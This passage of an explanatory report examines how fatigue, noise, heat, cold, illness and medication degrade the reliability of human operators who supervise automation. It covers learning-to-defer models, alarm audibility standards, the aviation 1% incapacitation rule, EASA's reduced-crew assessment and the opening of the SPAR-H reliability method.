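where *p* is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. For a session of 200 cases, its other settings give *p* = 10, *m* = 75 and *k* = 0.1.

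| Cases already reviewed | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 75 | 85% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 150 | 70% |

The designer then sets a workload constraint, which is a minimum and maximum share of cases to send to the person. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the model handles about 40% of cases. During training, the software incurs a growing penalty when it passes on too many or too few cases. This keeps the average share within the limits but does not guarantee a maximum for any one session.

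The software chooses whether the expert or the model decides, based on the case and the expert's workload so far. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right about a difficult scan. After 50 cases the expert is the better choice, but after 100 the model is. For an easy scan that the model would get right 97% of the time, the expert is still slightly more accurate after 50 cases. But each case brings the expert closer to the point where their accuracy falls steeply, so it may be better to save them for harder scans. The software can learn this trade-off because its training rewards correct decisions over the whole session.

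Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated experts and simulated fatigue curves, basing the curves' general shape on psychological research. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on several sets of images, including medical ones. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because a method that tracks workload has an advantage in a simulation where workload causes errors.

The simulation also leaves out much of what affects real reviewers. The expert's chance of error depends only on workload, not on how difficult the case is. In the simulation, short breaks do not help and waiting while the model works is not tiring, although monotonous monitoring does tire real people.

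To apply the method to rare dangers, the designer would also have to change FALCON's training, which gives equal credit for every correct decision. If 1 request in 200 is dangerous, a system that approves everything earns 99.5% of the possible credit. The training would have to penalize missing a dangerous request much more than stopping a harmless one.

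## Noise, heat and cold

Employers can rotate reviewers to relieve fatigue, but everyone on the rota may perform worse if the room they share is loud, hot or cold. Noise can hide sounds that operators need to hear, distract them, or make them work harder for the same result. Heat and cold can impair attention and thinking, and cold also makes fingers clumsy.

### Masked alarms and speech

Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. An extra 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, and an extra 3 dB means about twice as much. Most workplace figures are in dB(A), which gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best.

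One sound *masks* another when it makes the other inaudible or hard to recognise. Even a perfectly alert operator cannot respond to an alarm that background noise has masked. The current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics — Danger signals for public and work areas — Auditory danger signals* (2003), which the organisation confirmed in 2022, therefore sets minimum levels. An alarm must reach at least 65 dB(A) everywhere that people need to hear it. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

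- It is more than 15 dB(A) louder than the background noise.
- In at least one octave band, it exceeds the masked threshold by at least 10 dB.
- In at least one third-octave band, it exceeds the masked threshold by 13 dB.

An octave band is a range of frequencies whose upper limit is twice its lower limit. The masked threshold is the level at which people can just hear an alarm over the noise, allowing for hearing loss and ear protection.

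Suppose the ventilation in a control room produces 64 dB(A) at the operator's seat and the alarm reaches 80 dB(A). The margin is 16 dB, so the alarm passes. The company then installs a rack of computers that produces 62 dB(A) at the same seat. Decibels cannot simply be added together, so an engineer converts both levels to energy, adds them and converts the total back:

*L = 10 · log₁₀(10^(64/10) + 10^(62/10)) = 66.1 dB(A)*

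The margin is now 13.9 dB, so the alarm fails the 15 dB test even though the alarm itself hasn't changed. It might still comply by passing one of the frequency-band tests, particularly if the fan noise is low-pitched and the alarm is high-pitched. Otherwise the company could make the alarm slightly louder or the computers quieter. ISO requires a review of alarms at regular intervals and whenever the background noise changes, so installing the computers should have prompted one.

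An alarm must also be clearly different from other sounds and have only one meaning. Making it louder may not help an operator who has heard the same alarm hundreds of times without consequences.

The standard does not cover spoken warnings, which are harder to protect from noise because the listener needs to hear the details. An operator who misses the word "not" in "do not open valve three" may open the valve. In the pilot experiment *Influence of noise manipulation on retention in a simulated ICU ward round*, people took part in simulated intensive-care ward rounds and then answered questions about them. Noise reduced the odds of a correct answer by 27%. Someone who would answer 80% of questions correctly in quieter conditions would answer about 74% correctly in noise. The result could reflect masking, distraction or both.

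### Effects of noise by type and task

Noise can cause errors even when the operator hears everything that matters. Szalma and Hancock (2011), in *Noise Effects on Human Performance*, combined 797 results from 242 studies. On average, performance was 0.31 standard deviations worse in noise, so a typical person in noise performed about as well as someone at the 38th percentile in quieter conditions.

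| Task or type of noise | Average effect | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | −0.06 | 40 |
| Thinking and memory | −0.34 | 191 |
| Manual control | −0.47 | 11 |
| Spoken or written communication | −0.53 | 17 |
| Speech as background noise | −0.43 | 124 |
| Non-speech noise | −0.16 | 124 |
| Music | +0.09 | 6 |

The effect of noise on visual perception and the effect of music were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect of speech depends heavily on a few studies, and it doubled to −0.84 when Szalma and Hancock removed seven outliers.

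Noise reduced accuracy (−0.43) much more than speed (−0.14). If it affects people who review an AI agent's commands in the same way, a manager who tracks only how many requests they handle could miss the drop in accuracy.

Speech did the most harm when it was intermittent (−0.80). Continuous speech had a smaller effect that could have been zero, perhaps because people learn to ignore it. A colleague who makes occasional phone calls may be more distracting than a constant murmur of voices. Non-speech noise had a small effect when continuous (−0.24) and no reliable effect when intermittent.

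Researchers disagree about why speech is so disruptive. People monitor it to some extent even when they try to ignore it, so they may notice their own name in a conversation across the room. This suggests that its meaning draws attention away from the task. But the psychologist Dylan Jones argued that meaning is irrelevant, at least when people are trying to remember items in order. He proposed that a changing sound forms its own sequence in memory, which competes with the one the person is trying to keep. On his account, an operator remembering the order in which to close valves would be disrupted as much by speech in an unfamiliar language as by speech in a familiar one. His theory does not cover tasks such as reading an agent's plan, where unfamiliar speech might be less disruptive.

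The findings on loudness are also inconsistent. Among studies that compared noise with quiet, noise below about 75 dB did more harm (−0.35) than louder noise (−0.16). Among studies that compared two levels of noise, a large difference in loudness did more harm (−0.42) than a small one (−0.12). The quieter noise in the first set of studies may have done more harm because it included more speech, the most distracting sound, which experimenters tend to play at conversational levels. A noise limit that protects hearing will not necessarily protect concentration.

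Szalma and Hancock also report that brief exposure did more harm (−0.70) than longer exposure (−0.28), and suggest that people adapt. However, their dividing line was only 1.1 minutes. Most of the brief experiments also used intermittent noise, while most of the longer ones used continuous noise. Comparing experiments with the same pattern of noise removes most of the difference:

| Pattern of noise | Up to about a minute | Longer |
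|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | −0.79 (65 studies) | −0.70 (6 studies) |
| Continuous | −0.14 (4 studies) | −0.24 (46 studies) |

These results are therefore weak evidence that people adapt to noise, and they say little about an eight-hour shift.

Smith, another noise researcher, criticised the analysis for leaving out some areas of research and for conceptual problems in how it compared conditions. He also argued that meta-analysis limits the conclusions researchers can draw. Szalma and Hancock (2012) responded to these points in *What's All The Noise?*, but the wide variation between studies supports some of his caution. The averages are better for ranking likely problems than for predicting how many errors a particular operator will make.

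### Harmless noise, helpful noise and extra effort

Some experiments found that noise does no harm or even helps. In *Auditory Noise Facilitates Lower Visual Reaction Times in Humans*, 101 people responded faster to visual signals when they heard noise. In *Effects of additive sensory noise on cognition*, added noise did not significantly change speed or accuracy on seven mental tasks.

*Cognitive performance, creativity and stress levels of neurotypical young adults* describes a typing test in which people did worse in moderate noise. They made an average of 10.8 mistakes in white noise (a steady hiss) at 65 dB, compared with 7.4 at 45 dB and 7.3 in the room's ordinary background noise. They also took 23% longer to finish at 65 dB than at 45 dB.

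Noise may help people with simple or dull tasks by stimulating them. Szalma and Hancock cite an experiment in which noise improved performance on a short vigilance task, apparently by making people more engaged. A phone call had a similar benefit for Mackworth's observers. However, playing noise to bored operators is a poor remedy because it could mask an alarm.

People can also maintain their performance in noise by trying harder. *Effects of Noise Exposure and Mental Workload on Physiological Responses* describes an experiment in which participants performed several computer tasks at once. The researchers concluded from heart, brain and pupil measurements that people made more effort when the noise was louder or sharper (containing more high-pitched sound). Some signs of strain were lower in noise at 80 dB than in sharper noise at 75 dB, so reducing the sharpness of noise, as well as its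 volume, can make a room easier to work in.

The heart measurements are difficult to interpret because variability between heartbeats increased with noise, whereas researchers more often associate mental effort with a decrease. But earlier studies cited by Szalma and Hancock also found signs of extra effort in people's own ratings and stress hormones. If operators can sustain this effort for only a few hours, a short test will underestimate how much noise affects them over a whole shift.

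### Wet-bulb globe temperature

How hard it is to stay cool depends on more than air temperature. Sweat cools the body by evaporating, which happens slowly in humid or still air, and sunlight and hot machinery add heat directly. *Wet-bulb globe temperature* (WBGT) accounts for all of this by combining readings from different thermometers.

The *wet bulb* has a damp wick around it, so evaporation cools it much as sweat cools skin. The *globe* thermometer sits inside a black sphere that absorbs radiant heat. The *dry bulb* measures ordinary air temperature. The formulas are

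*indoors or in shade: WBGT = 0.7 × wet bulb + 0.3 × globe*

*outdoors in sunshine: WBGT = 0.7 × wet bulb + 0.2 × globe + 0.1 × dry bulb*

In a room without strong radiant heat, globe and dry-bulb thermometers read about the same, so researchers often use air temperature for both. If the cooling fails in a humid control room and the wet bulb reads 28°C and the air 35°C, the WBGT is 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 35 = 30.1°C. The table compares this with other illustrative cases.

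| Illustrative case | Wet bulb | Globe | Air | WBGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-conditioned control room | 16°C | 23°C | 23°C | 18.1°C |
| Cooling failure, dry air | 22°C | 35°C | 35°C | 25.9°C |
| Cooling failure, humid air | 28°C | 35°C | 35°C | 30.1°C |
| Roadside post in the sun | 28°C | 50°C | 35°C | 33.1°C |

The air temperature is the same in the last three cases, but the WBGT differs by more than 7°C. Working at a WBGT of 30°C is much harder than working in an ordinary room with an air temperature of 30°C.

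### Heat and cold by task

*Effects of hot and cold temperature exposure on performance* (Pilcher, Nadler and Busch, 2002) combined 515 results from 22 studies. Compared with comfortable conditions, performance was almost unchanged at a wet bulb globe temperature of 21 to 26.6°C (−0.02 standard deviations). It was 0.19 standard deviations worse between 26.7 and 32.2°C and 0.38 worse above that. In cold conditions, measured by air temperature, it was 0.20 standard deviations worse between 10 and 18.3°C and 0.36 worse at 10°C or below.

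By these averages, the dry room in the table would have little effect on an operator's performance, and the roadside post would have the most. Pilcher and colleagues describe the effect in the hottest band as a "14.88% decrement", which means that a typical person's performance fell from the 50th percentile to about the 35th, not that they made 15% more errors.

*A Meta-Analysis of Performance Response Under Thermal Stressors* (Hancock, Ross and Szalma, 2007) used a larger set of 49 publications and found similar average effects for heat (−0.29) and cold (−0.26). The two analyses grouped tasks differently, so some cells in the table are empty.

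| Task | Heat, Pilcher and colleagues (WBGT of 26.7°C or above) | Heat, Hancock and colleagues | Cold, Pilcher and colleagues | Cold, Hancock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | −0.06 | −0.26 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Attention and perception | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.20 | −1.13 |
| Mathematical tasks | −0.36 | | +0.04 | |
| Reasoning, learning and memory | +0.04 | | −0.77 | |
| All thinking tasks | | −0.23 | | +0.41 |
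| Manual control | | −0.31 | | −0.42 |

When Hancock and colleagues removed outlying studies from their analysis of the hottest conditions, the effect shrank to −0.29 for perception and −0.08 for speed, which is closer to the other analysis's results. Both analyses then suggest that heat impairs attention and perception by about a third of a standard deviation but hardly changes reaction time. An operator in a hot cab might therefore respond quickly to a warning tone but miss a small change on a display.

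Evidence on complex decisions is much weaker. Neither analysis has a category for tasks such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. The closest category is reasoning, learning and memory, for which Pilcher and colleagues had only four results, from two studies, at a WBGT of 26.7°C or above. That is too little to conclude that people can make complex decisions safely in extreme heat.

The analyses disagree most about cold. Pilcher and colleagues found that it considerably impaired reasoning, learning and memory, whereas Hancock and colleagues found that it improved thinking. This may be partly because Pilcher and colleagues counted each result separately, which gives more weight to experiments with many tests. Hancock and colleagues first averaged the results within each experiment, and they grouped different kinds of thinking together. When they removed one outlier from each analysis, people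 in the cold thought faster (+0.55) but were not reliably more accurate. Cooling a room to improve operators' judgement would be unwise.

Hancock and colleagues also examined a possible danger threshold at an *effective temperature* (an older index that combines heat and humidity) of 29.4°C, which they equate to a WBGT of 30.8°C. Above this threshold, the body gains heat faster than it can lose it, so its core temperature keeps rising. The average effects above and below the threshold were almost identical, at −0.25 and −0.27 respectively, but removing five outlying studies changed them to −0.36 and −0.17. Although the body's limit is well established, there is no well-established evidence that performance changes sharply at the same point.

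Their temperature bands may also contain errors. The printed formula for estimating WBGT uses relative humidity where the usual approximation uses water vapour pressure, so it gives a comfortable room at 23°C and 50% humidity a WBGT of 36.6°C. This could be a misprint, but the paper also lists experiments at effective temperatures of 60°C and even 85°C, which people could not have survived for long. If the researchers used the formula as printed, they placed some humid experiments in hotter bands than they should have.

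### Short and long exposure

Pilcher and colleagues found that heat and cold impaired performance much more on tasks shorter than an hour (−0.51) than on longer ones (−0.07). But people who had spent at least an hour in the heat or cold before starting a task did much worse (−0.47) than people who started immediately (−0.10). In the cold, the effect of an hour or more of prior exposure was −0.96, based on only three studies.

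Pilcher and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a task they are doing in uncomfortable temperatures, but struggle with a new task after long exposure. This could be a serious problem for people who supervise automation. An operator who has watched routine displays in a hot cab for two hours may suddenly need to diagnose a fault or take manual control, and practice at monitoring may not help with either.

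The explanation is uncertain because the long and short exposures mostly come from different experiments. Researchers cannot safely keep people in extreme conditions for many hours, so longer studies tend to use milder ones. Hancock and colleagues found average effects of −0.13 for exposures of less than one hour, −0.60 for one to two hours, −0.76 for two to three hours and −0.15 for longer exposures. They attribute the smaller effect in the longest exposures to milder temperatures. A better test would give the same people the same unfamiliar task after different lengths of exposure to the same temperature.

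Most of the heat experiments used people who were not acclimatised. Their averages may therefore overstate the effect of heat on a field worker in late summer, though perhaps not on a technician sent from an air-conditioned office to a hot plant.

### Cold hands

In the cold, the body conserves heat by reducing blood flow to the hands. Fingers lose feeling, strength and flexibility, which makes it harder to turn a small knob or press the right part of a touchscreen. Gloves keep the hands warmer but can also make these tasks harder. An operator can therefore notice a fault promptly and choose the right response but carry it out too late.

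The meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues does not give a reliable figure for this delay. Cold impaired manual tasks overall (−0.42), but results varied greatly between experiments. With one outlier removed from each analysis, the effects were −0.24 on accuracy (four studies) and +0.06 on speed (three studies), and neither differed reliably from zero. Hancock and colleagues also excluded experiments that cooled only part of the body, so they could not isolate the effect of cold hands.

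Employers could measure the delay directly by having operators use the actual controls after an hour in the cold, with and without gloves. The test should time recognition and movement separately, because heated grips or larger buttons can speed up only the movement.

### The arousal and adaptability accounts

The traditional explanation for these effects is that performance follows an upside-down U, improving as *arousal*, or general alertness, rises to a moderate level and declining as it rises further. The psychologist Donald Broadbent applied this idea to noise, arguing that noise raises arousal and narrows attention. This helps at first because people ignore irrelevant information, but with too much arousal they start to ignore relevant information too. Performance on difficult tasks declines sooner because it peaks at a lower level of arousal.

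In 1989, Hancock and Warm proposed the *maximal adaptability model*, in which people can maintain their performance over a wide range of conditions by adjusting their effort. When the demands become too great or too small, adaptation fails and performance drops sharply and erratically. The model is also called the extended U because the curve of performance against demand has a broad, flat top. Noise and heat take up mental resources that people need for the task, and Hancock and Warm treat the task itself as a source of stress.

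| Finding | Arousal account | Adaptability model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise impairs thinking and communication more than visual perception | Predicted | Predicted |
| Speech is more disruptive than other noise | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Heat impairs perception more than thinking | Opposite predicted | Opposite predicted, if demanding tasks suffer most |
| Results vary more in extreme heat | No clear prediction | Predicted |

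The effect of speech is the strongest evidence against the arousal account, because if arousal explained everything, a sound's loudness would matter more than its type. The different effects of noise and heat are also hard to explain with a single scale of arousal, because the same tasks should be vulnerable to both.

In the analysis by Pilcher and colleagues, average performance follows an upside-down U as temperature rises. But they did not measure arousal, and a curve like this would follow from any theory in which both extreme heat and extreme cold impair performance.

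Support for the adaptability model is also limited. In the study by Hancock and colleagues, the variance between results was 1.82 in the hottest band but 0.11 in one of the milder bands. They interpret this as a sign that adaptation becomes unstable. But the variance is between experiments, which may have used different tasks and exposure times, so it does not show that individual operators became more erratic.

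Szalma and Hancock conclude that the model explains most of their findings on noise. However, Hancock helped create the model and also co-wrote the analysis of temperature. The model also predicted that longer exposure to noise would be more harmful, but on average it was less harmful. Szalma and Hancock suggested that people had needed time to adapt. A theory that can explain either result is hard to disprove. The average was probably misleading, though, because the shorter experiments used a different pattern of noise.

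The arousal account implies that performance declines gradually as conditions move away from the ideal. But if the adaptability model is right, an operator may seem fine until shortly before performance collapses, so managers should look for signs that operators are working harder or performing less consistently before average scores fall.

### Control rooms, vehicles and field posts

The findings on speech and masked alarms are the most relevant to people in an air-conditioned control room. Remote agents who hear colleagues answering calls may become less accurate without noticeably slowing down. Each new computer or fan can also bring the background noise closer to the volume of an alarm.

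The findings on heat rarely apply there, because a WBGT of about 18°C is below all the hot bands that Pilcher and colleagues studied. Cold could matter if a company keeps the room below 18°C to protect its equipment, but their average for 10 to 18.3°C cannot show how much difference one or two degrees makes.

Heat matters more in a parked test vehicle, a plant with hot machinery or a roadside post. Plants can also be loud enough to require ear protection, and engineers must account for that protection when they check whether workers can hear an alarm. ISO recommends adding visual signals where background noise exceeds 100 dB(A). Cold hands are mainly a concern for people who operate controls outdoors or in unheated vehicles. Both temperature analyses excluded tests in cold water.

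If the cooling fails, an ordinary control room can have the same problems as a hot plant. The computers that run the automation may also overheat, so the system could start making more errors just as the operator becomes less likely to notice them. Several alarms might sound at once and mask each other or the voices of colleagues trying to work out what has failed.

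## Illness, medication and sudden incapacity

An operator who works through a cold or another mild illness can still do the job, though perhaps less reliably. Medication that dulls attention and the after-effects of an infection can impair operators who no longer feel ill. An operator who collapses at the controls cannot do the job and may be unable to call for help. Much of the evidence on sudden collapse comes from aviation, which has an explicit formula for how much of this risk to accept.

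### Colds and influenza

At the Common Cold Unit in Salisbury, England, the psychologist Andrew Smith tested volunteers whom doctors had deliberately infected with cold or influenza viruses. With this method, researchers know which virus a person has and can test them before the illness begins, but volunteers in quarantine are not doing their normal jobs.

*Behavioral Effects of Upper Respiratory Tract Illnesses* summarises this research and warns against generalising from one infection to another. Influenza made people worse at detecting signals when the time and place were uncertain, which is much of what a supervisor of automation has to do. It also impaired performance on tests such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Colds mainly affected hand–eye coordination, so they may matter more to an operator who has to steer. A later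 study, which used laboratory tests to identify the virus, found the same effects in people who had caught influenza naturally. Glandular fever, which also causes fever and aches, had similar effects.

Smith found that performance could decline during the incubation period, before any symptoms appeared, and could remain impaired after they had gone. An operator who stays at home only while feeling ill may therefore work some days while impaired, and may infect colleagues before symptoms appear.

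The immune response itself may cause some of the impairment. Injections of alpha interferon, a protein that the body releases during viral infections, reproduced the effects of influenza. But *Acute inflammation and psychomotor slowing* found little effect in 22 healthy volunteers who were injected with a bacterial molecule that causes inflammation and, on another occasion, with a placebo. Three hours later, inflammation had not changed their reaction times or errors on two short tests, although they rated their performance as worse and made less effort.

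These results may be compatible, because influenza lasts for days and the tests in the second study were simpler. Twenty-two people are also too few to rule out a small effect. In an exploratory analysis, reaction times fluctuated more during inflammation. If that is right, average speed could hide occasional lapses, as it can after sleep loss.

### Sedating antihistamines

Operators with hay fever or a cold may take an antihistamine. Older antihistamines such as diphenhydramine (sold in the US as Benadryl) often cause drowsiness, while newer ones such as fexofenadine (Allegra) rarely do. *Effects of Fexofenadine, Diphenhydramine, and Alcohol on Driving Performance* (Weiler, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2000) compared both drugs with alcohol. Forty drivers with hay fever, aged 25 to 44, each completed four sessions in a driving simulator, a week apart. They received a different treatment for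 each session, in random order: 50 mg of diphenhydramine, 60 mg of fexofenadine, enough alcohol to reach a blood concentration of about 0.1%, or a placebo. Neither the drivers nor the researchers knew which treatment the drivers had received.

The participants' main task was to follow a car whose speed kept changing. They did this well after drinking alcohol, but did worse on secondary tasks. They followed the car worst after taking diphenhydramine. They were worse at staying in lane after alcohol or diphenhydramine than after fexofenadine, and they drove similarly after fexofenadine and the placebo.

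Drivers' response times to a vehicle that unexpectedly blocked the road did not differ significantly between treatments. Diphenhydramine mainly affected sustained attention, which a test of emergency reactions alone would have missed. Drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness also poorly predicted how badly they drove.

Aventis, which sold Allegra, funded the trial. According to Pink Sheet (2000), a pharmaceutical trade publication, Benadryl's maker Warner-Lambert called the design "seriously flawed". Both companies had a commercial interest in the result. The claim that diphenhydramine is worse than alcohol depends on the measure and applies to a single dose, so it may not hold for someone who takes the drug every day. The comparison between the two antihistamines is more useful, because an operator with hay fever can often switch to one that does not cause drowsiness.

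### Cognition after COVID-19

In 2024, Adam Hampshire and colleagues published results from almost 113,000 adults in England who completed eight online tests of memory, reasoning and other abilities. People who recovered from COVID-19 within four weeks scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on average than people without a confirmed infection. Those whose symptoms lasted at least 12 weeks and then cleared up scored 0.24 lower, and those who still had symptoms scored 0.42 lower. The deficits were larger in people infected early in the pandemic than in those infected with later variants.

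A difference of 0.23 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. That could matter across a large workforce, but it is little help in predicting how one operator will perform. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the recovered group would still outscore a randomly chosen person from the uninfected group about 44% of the time.

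The study also compared different people, most of whom had not taken the tests before their infection. Researchers can adjust for age, education and health, but cannot be sure that the two groups would have scored the same without the infection. A low score would not show that a particular person had declined, or that they could no longer supervise a machine. Testing operators on the tasks they do at work, and comparing the results with their own earlier ones, would give much better evidence of fitness.

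### Working while ill

Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, surveyed European pilots for a project commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Of the 6,300 usable responses, 4,161 described a specific kind of incapacitation or impairment that the pilot had experienced or seen. Fatigue accounted for 39% of these answers, stomach upsets for 28%, infections such as influenza and COVID-19 for 14%, and ear, nose and throat problems for 10%.

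Several pilots with infections had felt unwell before a flight but flew anyway because the medical services where they were staying were poor. Some blamed company pressure. On average, pilots reported being ill and nearly or completely unfit to fly once every 625 flight hours.

The survey is better evidence of why pilots fly while ill than of how often they do. Its answers imply that a pilot takes over from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flight hours. That is more than 200 times the rate in an earlier study of US airline pilots, which found 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. Part of the gap arises because many pilots counted colleagues who had fallen asleep. A few extreme answers also raised the averages. Some pilots, for example, said they had questioned a colleague's fitness 999 times. Pilots with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond,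 and a further 4,646 started the survey but did not finish it. But official figures miss many milder cases because airlines do not systematically report partial incapacitation.

Employers often rely on operators to declare themselves unfit, but operators may have good reasons not to. According to Rutten and colleagues, pilots' medical examinations miss at least half of mental health problems because pilots fear losing their licences. Questionnaires help little because pilots can easily guess the right answers. An operator who loses pay when absent has a similar reason to hide an illness.

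Even honest operators cannot report an infection before it causes symptoms, and the drivers on diphenhydramine judged their own impairment poorly. Aviation doctors use the term *subtle incapacitation* for a mild loss of alertness or judgement that is hard to notice. A pilot in this state may sincerely deny that anything is wrong.

### The 1% rule

No medical examination can rule out a pilot having a heart attack in flight, so regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. Under the *1% rule*, a pilot may fly with a second pilot if their risk of a suddenly incapacitating illness is no more than 1% a year. According to slides from the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, the rule was developed for heart disease and dates from the early 1980s.

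The rule's target is no more than one fatal accident from medical incapacitation in a billion flight hours. The target starts from one accident in 10 million hours from all causes. It allows a tenth of all accidents to come from operational causes, including pilots, and a tenth of those operational accidents to come from medical incapacitation.

The first step is to convert the annual risk to an hourly rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so

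*0.01 ÷ 8,760 = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour*

The rule rounds the year to 10,000 hours, which gives a rate of one incapacitation per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). It uses all the hours in a year because illness can strike on or off duty.

The next step is to estimate how often an incapacitation would occur at a dangerous moment. The rule assumes a one-hour flight in which only the first and last three minutes are critical, or 10% of the flight. Finally, it needs the chance that the second pilot fails to take over. In a simulator study published in 1984, the second pilot failed in 1 of 400 incapacitations. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the rule uses a more cautious 1 in 100. Multiplying the three numbers gives

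*10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour*

which is exactly the target.

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not adopted the rule, rechecked it with newer data in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*. They assumed that flights last two hours and that only 3% of flight time is critical. Using a slightly higher hourly rate of 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, they calculated 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a third of the original figure.

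They consider the chance that the second pilot fails to be one of the weakest assumptions. Another is that the second pilot *always* copes outside the critical minutes. Their general formula shows why this matters:

*accidents per hour = N × C × P + N × D × (1 − P)*

where *N* is the number of incapacitations per hour and *P* is the critical share of the flight. *C* and *D* are the chances that an incapacitation leads to an accident during critical and non-critical time. The 1% rule sets *D* to zero. But if the second pilot failed even once in 1,000 incapacitations during non-critical time, the second half of the formula would add 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ to the updated result. That is three times the risk from the critical minutes, and enough to exceed the target.

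The rule also assumes that one pilot's incapacitation is independent of the other's. This is reasonable for heart attacks but not for a loss of cabin pressure, which can disable both pilots at once. Investigators found that this happened on a Helios Airways flight that crashed in 2005.

### Removing the second pilot

With a lone pilot, the factor of 1 in 100 no longer applies because nobody else can take over. The rule treats the flight outside critical time as safe only because it assumes a second pilot will take control, so the 10% factor for critical time doesn't apply either, unless the aircraft can continue and land safely by itself.

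| | 1% rule | FAA update | Lone pilot, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacitations per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Share of flight in which incapacitation is dangerous | 10% | 3% | 100% |
| Chance that nobody takes over | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Fatal accidents per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

The risk of an accident caused by pilot incapacitation is a thousand times higher with a lone pilot. To meet the original target, that pilot's annual risk of incapacitation would have to be 0.001% instead of 1%. Simons and colleagues (2019, cited by Rutten and colleagues) used cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions in the general population, adjusted for pilots' lower mortality, to estimate the hourly risk of sudden and complete incapacitation. Even their lowest estimate for pilots aged 25 to 44, 1.14 × 10⁻⁹, is slightly above the target. For ages 55 to 64, the estimates range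 from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. Stricter medical examinations alone therefore cannot replace the second pilot.

The calculation is very different for an operator who only watches a system that keeps working. In the illustrative table near the start, the automation makes two hazardous errors per 1,000 hours, and the rested operator misses 5% of them. Suppose this operator collapses once in a million hours and nobody notices for half an hour. The automation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a hazardous error in that half hour, so a collapse leads to an uncaught error about once in a billion hours.

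For this kind of job, mild illness is a much bigger problem than sudden collapse. If an operator works through one week of influenza a year and misses 6% of errors that week instead of 5%, the illness causes about 400 times as many uncaught errors as collapse. This comparison does not apply to someone driving or flying manually, because their collapse immediately creates a hazard.

### The 2025 European assessment

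Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, which the 1% rule treats as the critical minutes. But it would no longer be safe to assume, as the rule does, that an incapacitation during the cruise is harmless. To meet the original target, the aircraft and the pilot woken from sleep would together have to cope with at least 999 of every 1,000 incapacitations.

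Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this proposal for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using published research, interviews, the pilot survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that safety equivalent to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated".

A pilot flying alone who became ill would have no colleague in the next seat to notice. In an older study of simulated subtle incapacitation, a fellow pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no monitoring equipment that could match a fellow pilot. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but they would often discover a problem later than a fellow pilot would, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

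The replacement would also have just woken up. Solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, while current rules allow cockpit naps of up to 45 minutes. The researchers found evidence that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

One simulator experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire, but few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. During the solo period, 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

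A lone pilot also has nobody to catch ordinary mistakes. In the other experiment, a pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned. Even toilet breaks would be difficult, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours on average, and an upset stomach could force a pilot to leave the controls while the colleague was still groggy.

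The assessment does not rule out safe reduced-crew flying. Manufacturers withheld details of the systems they were developing, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge whether these would compensate for the missing pilot. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) agree that regulators need a new method of assessing medical risk, because the 1% rule relies on a second pilot to reduce risk by a factor of 1,000. Simons also worked on the EASA project, so this agreement is not fully independent evidence.

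EASA accepted the conclusion and called for better cockpit technology and more research. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency will first focus on a "smart cockpit" that could reduce pilots' workload. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that EASA does not expect to decide on new rules until the end of the decade.

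## Turning operator conditions into error probabilities

The 1% rule covers operators who collapse, but most unfit operators stay at their posts and perform somewhat worse. Engineers estimate how much worse with *human reliability analysis*, which starts from a base error probability for a type of task and adjusts it for the conditions. Two of the simplest methods are SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985.

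### SPAR-H

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides the method into five steps. The analyst first decides whether the operator has to diagnose something, carry out an action, or both. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking, from interpreting a display to deciding what to do, and has a base error probability of 0.01. "Action" means simple execution, such as pressing a button, and has a base error probability of 0.001. Most tasks include both, because people rarely act without thinking first.

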